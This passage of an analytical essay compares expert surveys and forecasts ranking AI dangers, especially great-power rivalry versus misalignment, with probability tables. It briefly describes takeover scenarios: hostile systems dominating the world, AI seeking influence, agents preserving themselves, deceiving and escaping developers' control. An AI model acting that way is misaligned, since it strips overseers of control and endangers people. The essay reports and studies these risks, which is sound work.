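| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Misalignment | 125 | 3.44 or less | about 17% | 9% |
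| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

The 17% for misalignment is calculated from the published figures, which show a fall of 8 percentage points to 9%. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. It is tied for the highest mean severity but has a lower chance of catastrophe than weapons and cyberattacks.

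Those two results are compatible. An expert who gives 50 points each to levels 3 and 4 has a mean of 3.5 and sees no chance of catastrophe. Another who gives 75 points to level 3 and 25 to level 5 has the same mean but sees a 25% chance. The experts seem to have expected a race to do a lot of damage, but less often on the largest scale.

The list can't show whether deliberate harm or accident is the bigger danger. The top category, "dangerous capabilities", covers abilities such as deception and weapons design, including the harm they cause through malicious people, misaligned systems and malfunctions. "Competitive dynamics" leaves out much of the harm rivalry causes. If a state builds autonomous weapons because it fears a rival, the harm from those weapons belongs under weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap, so adding up the percentages would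 count some catastrophes twice.

With precautions, the risk from competitive dynamics falls by more than half, while the risk from weapons and cyberattacks falls by about 43%. But rivalry is a major reason why governments and companies fail to take precautions, so an expert who imagines them taking precautions has already assumed that part of the problem is solved. The larger fall for competitive dynamics therefore may not mean that a race is easier to make safe than a weapon. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask how feasible the precautions were, and described them only briefly, so different experts may have had different policies in mind. The 7% is best read as the risk that would remain if competitors managed to restrain themselves to some extent, not as evidence that they will.

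### What the experts counted as a catastrophe

"Catastrophe" meant more than a million deaths, a financial loss of $100 billion, or an intangible harm such as a total surveillance state. American government agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so a million deaths would be equivalent to over $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. An expert who thought mainly about money could therefore give a high chance of "catastrophe" without expecting anything close to a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some risks already do more damage than that.

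The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If these were 18 independent risks of 10% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this kind of conclusion, because the catastrophes are probably correlated. One attack on a power grid, for example, could involve dangerous capabilities, a cyberattack and a failure of regulation.

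The order near the top is also uncertain, because the interval for competitive dynamics overlaps with those for dangerous capabilities, weapons and power centralisation. Another group of experts could easily have ranked them differently. The intervals reflect only how much these experts' answers varied, so they would be just as narrow if the whole panel were wrong in the same direction.

Experts who rate only their own field may rate it too highly, since people often choose to study a risk because it worries them. Saeri and colleagues therefore also let everyone choose up to three main concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Neither competitive dynamics nor misalignment was in the top five. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so even the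 leading concern got only about twice the support expected by chance.

The panel was not a random sample of experts. Some members had nominated themselves, and about four fifths of those who gave a region were from Europe or North America. Only 12 said they worked in government and nine at frontier AI companies, so few had direct experience of the decisions that drive a race.

### How the grouping of scenarios changes their rank

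Older surveys mostly asked how dangerous AI is as a whole. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a 2012–2014 survey in which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom questioned 550 people with some claim to expertise. Those in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 20%, while technical researchers put it at about 7%. Both figures may be too high, because people who find the question silly are less likely to answer it.

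In August 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett tried to find out which kind of catastrophe experts had in mind. They wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance and received 75 replies. The researchers had to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and then divide 100% among the ways it might have happened:

- One hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
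- Many systems learn to seek influence and eventually take it from people.
- AI pursues goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about.
- People fight a war that would not have been an existential catastrophe without AI.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI, outside such a war.
- Something else happens.

The median answers for the five named scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "something else" was 20%. The first three scenarios all involve misaligned AI, and the median respondent gave them 50% in total, although the separate medians make war look as important as misalignment. If Clarke and his colleagues had described misalignment as one scenario and divided war into three, for example into nuclear, biological and autonomous warfare, the medians might have made misalignment look like by far the biggest danger.

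Individual researchers had much more definite views than the similar medians suggest. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave 70% or more, and almost all respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less. But they had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (completely uncertain) to 6 (completely certain). Since all of them worked on AI safety or governance and answered more than two years before ChatGPT's release, the survey is now mainly useful as history.

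### What AI researchers worry about

In 2023 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and several colleagues surveyed a much wider group, 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Their paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), reports how much concern the researchers thought eleven scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The table shows the share who answered "substantial" or "extreme" for each scenario.

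| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI spreads false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| AI manipulates public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| Dangerous groups use AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI makes economic inequality worse | 71% |

Several of the leading scenarios are forms of deliberate harm. Scenarios in which powerful AI systems have the wrong goals were on the list but not in the top five. The list didn't include war between great powers or a race between developers, so their absence from the top isn't evidence of how worried researchers were about rivalry.

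"Concern" also combines how likely something is with how bad it would be. Almost everyone can agree that deepfakes deserve concern, because they already exist. Far fewer people may be concerned about an AI takeover, even if those who are think it would be far worse. Ranking risks by the number of worried people therefore favours common harms over rare catastrophes. When Grace and her colleagues asked about misalignment directly, 54% of respondents called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But respondents did not generally think that working on it was more valuable than working on other AI problems.

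The wording of the question also affected estimates of extinction. Some researchers gave the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and their median was 5%. Others gave the probability that this would happen because humans couldn't control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The second outcome is one case of the first, so it can't be more likely. The averages were closer, at 16.2% and 19.4%, but the average for the second outcome was still higher.

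Naming a cause may make a disaster easier to imagine, in which case a survey that describes misalignment in detail and mentions war only briefly could make misalignment look like a larger risk. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took part in the survey and later regretted it, had the opposite complaint. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions encouraged "baseless speculation about human extinction" because they didn't specify how it would happen. Grace replied that it was important to know whether most AI researchers considered existential risk a concern. She is right, but the order of the two medians is a good reason not to treat a difference between 5% and 10% as meaningful.

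### A million deaths or extinction

Whether experts rank AI or nuclear war as the larger risk can depend on the size of the disaster. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) estimated the risks to humanity up to 2100 and tried to persuade one another. In the table, a catastrophe kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, and extinction leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. The figures are medians, and those for experts include only specialists in the risk concerned.

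| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, but a hostile superintelligence might not. The same forecasts could therefore justify putting nuclear war first to prevent hundreds of millions of deaths, or AI first to prevent extinction.

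The experts ranked AI first for both outcomes. Their ranking is harder to interpret because AI specialists estimated the danger from AI and nuclear specialists the danger from nuclear weapons, and either group may have exaggerated the danger from its own subject. The superforecasters' record gives limited reason to trust them more, since it consists mostly of short-term questions about politics and economics. They have also underestimated AI progress. In the tournament they gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025.

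The Forecasting Research Institute asked a new panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI catastrophes between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives their forecasts for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance of such an event by 2050 at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70%, and the median member of the public at 35%.

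Forecasters most often expected an AI disaster with dozens of deaths to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. AI-assisted or autonomous military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people's deliberate use of AI as a weapon. At this scale, the leading causes include both deliberate harm and accidents, and none requires an AI to take power from humanity.

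These answers also cast doubt on the percentages in the Delphi study. The 2026 forecasters gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Combined with the experts' 62%, this implies a roughly 15% chance by 2031 of a disaster of any kind that kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion. Yet Saeri and colleagues' experts gave dangerous capabilities alone a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even though their threshold for deaths was 1 million.

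Differences in method explain some of the gap. The Delphi experts also counted intangible harms, and the study reports averages, which a few very high answers can raise, while the forecasting figures are medians. These differences probably do not explain the whole gap. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panel of AI risk specialists may be less well calibrated than forecasters and more worried than other experts. The Delphi study is therefore better evidence of how specialists rank the dangers than of how likely each one is.

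If AI progresses rapidly, a year's ordinary fraud could add up to nearly $100 billion, a level of loss that counts as catastrophic in the Delphi study. The FBI received reports of nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025. Assuming rapid progress, the 2026 experts saw a one-in-four chance that the annual figure would be $93 billion or more by 2031.

### The next five years or the next century

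A survey that covers a short period favours dangers that already exist. Suppose that each year, cyberattacks have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a takeover by superintelligent AI is impossible for ten years and then has a 2% chance each year. Over five years, the chance of catastrophe is about 5% for cyberattacks and zero for a takeover. Over 50 years, it is 39% for cyberattacks and 55% for a takeover. An expert who believed these figures would rank cyberattacks first in a five-year survey and takeover first in a 50-year one.

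Experts' risk estimates also depend heavily on the pace of AI progress. In the 2026 forecasts, "rapid" progress meant that by 2030 AI could match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks, and "slow" progress meant that it was only a capable assistant. The median expert gave the following chances that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than 10% of humanity.

| Pace of AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
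|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk of a global catastrophe to AI if AI progress was rapid, and about 30% if it was slow. Whether AI ranks above all other dangers combined therefore depends on how fast people expect it to improve.

Both optimists and pessimists on the panel thought faster progress was more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt. Since rivalry is one reason for fast progress, the difference between the two rows is weak evidence of how much a race could matter. But it isn't an estimate of rivalry's effect, because AI could also improve quickly without a race, and the systems in the rapid scenario are far more capable as well as arriving earlier. None of these surveys included a direct question about how much lower the risk would be if companies and states stopped competing.

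In a later Forecasting Research Institute project, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. After two months of discussion, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Many of the sceptics still saw AI as a real danger in the distant future. When the groups considered a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, their estimates were much closer, at about 40% for the worried group and about 30% for the sceptics.

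### Why experts disagree

Much of the disagreement is about what advanced AI will be like. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). Their beliefs fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool that had no goals of its own and that its users could always switch off. Others saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent that would try to preserve itself and gain control.

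Whether experts see AI as a tool or as an uncontrollable agent matters for how they rank rivalry and misalignment, although Field didn't ask respondents to compare the two. A tool does harm when someone misuses it or when it breaks, so a person who thinks of AI as a tool has reason to worry most about wars, criminals and careless companies. Which country or company owns the AI matters less to a person who expects an uncontrollable agent, because the owner won't be able to control it.

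The two camps also differ in what they know. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such ideas, while AI safety researchers knew somewhat less about ordinary machine learning. When asked whether catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

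Field concludes that better explanations of the basic concepts would help. That may be true, but the causation could run the other way, since people who aren't worried about AI have little reason to read about AI safety. The sample is also small, with only about ten safety researchers, most from a single fellowship programme, and only one in ten of the people he contacted replied. Still, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so they disagree more about how large these risks are than about whether they deserve attention.

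People's work affects their answers in other ways. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in the field of existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. They have thought about the question for longer than most AI researchers, but few people would devote their careers to a danger they considered negligible. Their agreement with one another is therefore weak evidence, though it would be a mistake to ignore them because of this bias, as it would be to ignore epidemiologists on pandemics.

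Many national security officials would have to manage a race, which gives them a different reason to care about the answer. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) describes a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the project.

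The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% of respondents put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above their own threshold for continuing to pursue American leadership in AI. If they took this threshold to mean the most risk they would accept, a majority thought the race had already reached or passed that limit. One respondent nevertheless expected safety to "continue to occupy a back seat" to rapid development. The survey closed before the 2026 cybersecurity incidents in which developers lost control of their models. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the lead author, is sure that these incidents would have influenced the results.

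### How individual analysts rank the dangers

Individual estimates vary even more than survey averages. Field notes that Roman Yampolskiy, whose classification of dangerous AI includes malevolent design, gives a 99% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, thinks the chance is effectively zero. In the discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a reader who had collected many estimates warned that most are not directly comparable, because people define the catastrophe differently and attach different conditions to their estimates.

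The International AI Safety Report 2026, the best-known official assessment, does not rank the risks. More than 100 experts wrote it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market, but gives no probability of catastrophe for any group. Competition appears mainly as a pressure that makes the risks harder to manage. Leaving out a ranking is sensible for a report that has to be acceptable to many governments, but it gives little help to an official deciding which danger to spend money on first.

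Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute rank misalignment far above every other AI risk. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if any group builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. On this view, nobody can win a race to superintelligence, and there is little reason to worry about a dictator misusing it, since no dictator could control it. Rivalry still matters a great deal to them because it gives people a reason to build superintelligence, and they call for an international agreement to prevent that.

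Yudkowsky and Soares rank misalignment first because they believe that superintelligence is coming, that current methods would fail to control it, and that nobody would survive the failure. They could hold this view even if they thought war was more likely over the next few years. Their ranking depends almost entirely on whether developers can learn to control a superintelligence before they build one. If alignment is only moderately hard, who controls the system matters more, and deliberate harm ranks higher.

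In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord also ranked misalignment well above nuclear war. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in ten from unaligned AI and about one in a thousand from nuclear war. He thought a nuclear war was quite possible, but that enough people would probably survive to rebuild civilisation.

Ord also treated great-power war as a risk factor, and guessed that about a tenth of all existential risk over the century would disappear if everyone knew that the great powers would not fight. Since he put the total risk at about one in six, war between them would contribute more than one percentage point, at least ten times as much as nuclear war does as a direct cause. This is partly because states that fear war find it harder to cooperate against other dangers.

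Ord's numbers are informed guesses that he presents as rough, and they predate the current generation of AI. But the contrast between one in a thousand and more than one in a hundred doesn't depend on the exact figures, because it comes from comparing a risk with a risk factor.

Dafoe gives rivalry more prominence than Ord or Yudkowsky and Soares do. He argues that security competition between great powers can create extreme, even existential, risks and is among the hardest things to govern. His argument is partly about how hard the problem is to solve rather than how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. The danger people least know how to control might deserve the most attention, even if another is somewhat more likely to kill them.

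He uses a simple model to estimate how much risk leaders might accept. Two leaders compete for a prize by raising the risk of nuclear war until one of them gives way, and both bear the risk they have created. Under standard assumptions, each is willing on average to accept an expected loss equal to a third of what the prize is worth to them. If a leader would gain as much from winning the AI race as they would lose from nuclear war, they could therefore rationally accept a 33% chance of nuclear war.

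The 33% figure depends on how highly the leader values victory, so it is not a forecast. A leader who thought the prize worth a tenth as much would accept only about a 3% risk. Dafoe also thinks a real race could be much worse than the modeled one. The model's players understand the game, whereas real leaders may be playing it for the first time, may care about winning for its own sake, and may each believe their own side is the more careful one.

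He also expects military AI to be harder to control than nuclear weapons, because dangerous uses are difficult to separate from profitable ones, governments can't easily see what their rivals have deployed, and the risks are harder to understand. States with enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack and strike back also gain little from building more. China, for example, kept fewer than 300 warheads for nearly six decades. In AI, each further improvement may continue to bring an advantage, so a state might never feel safe enough to stop.
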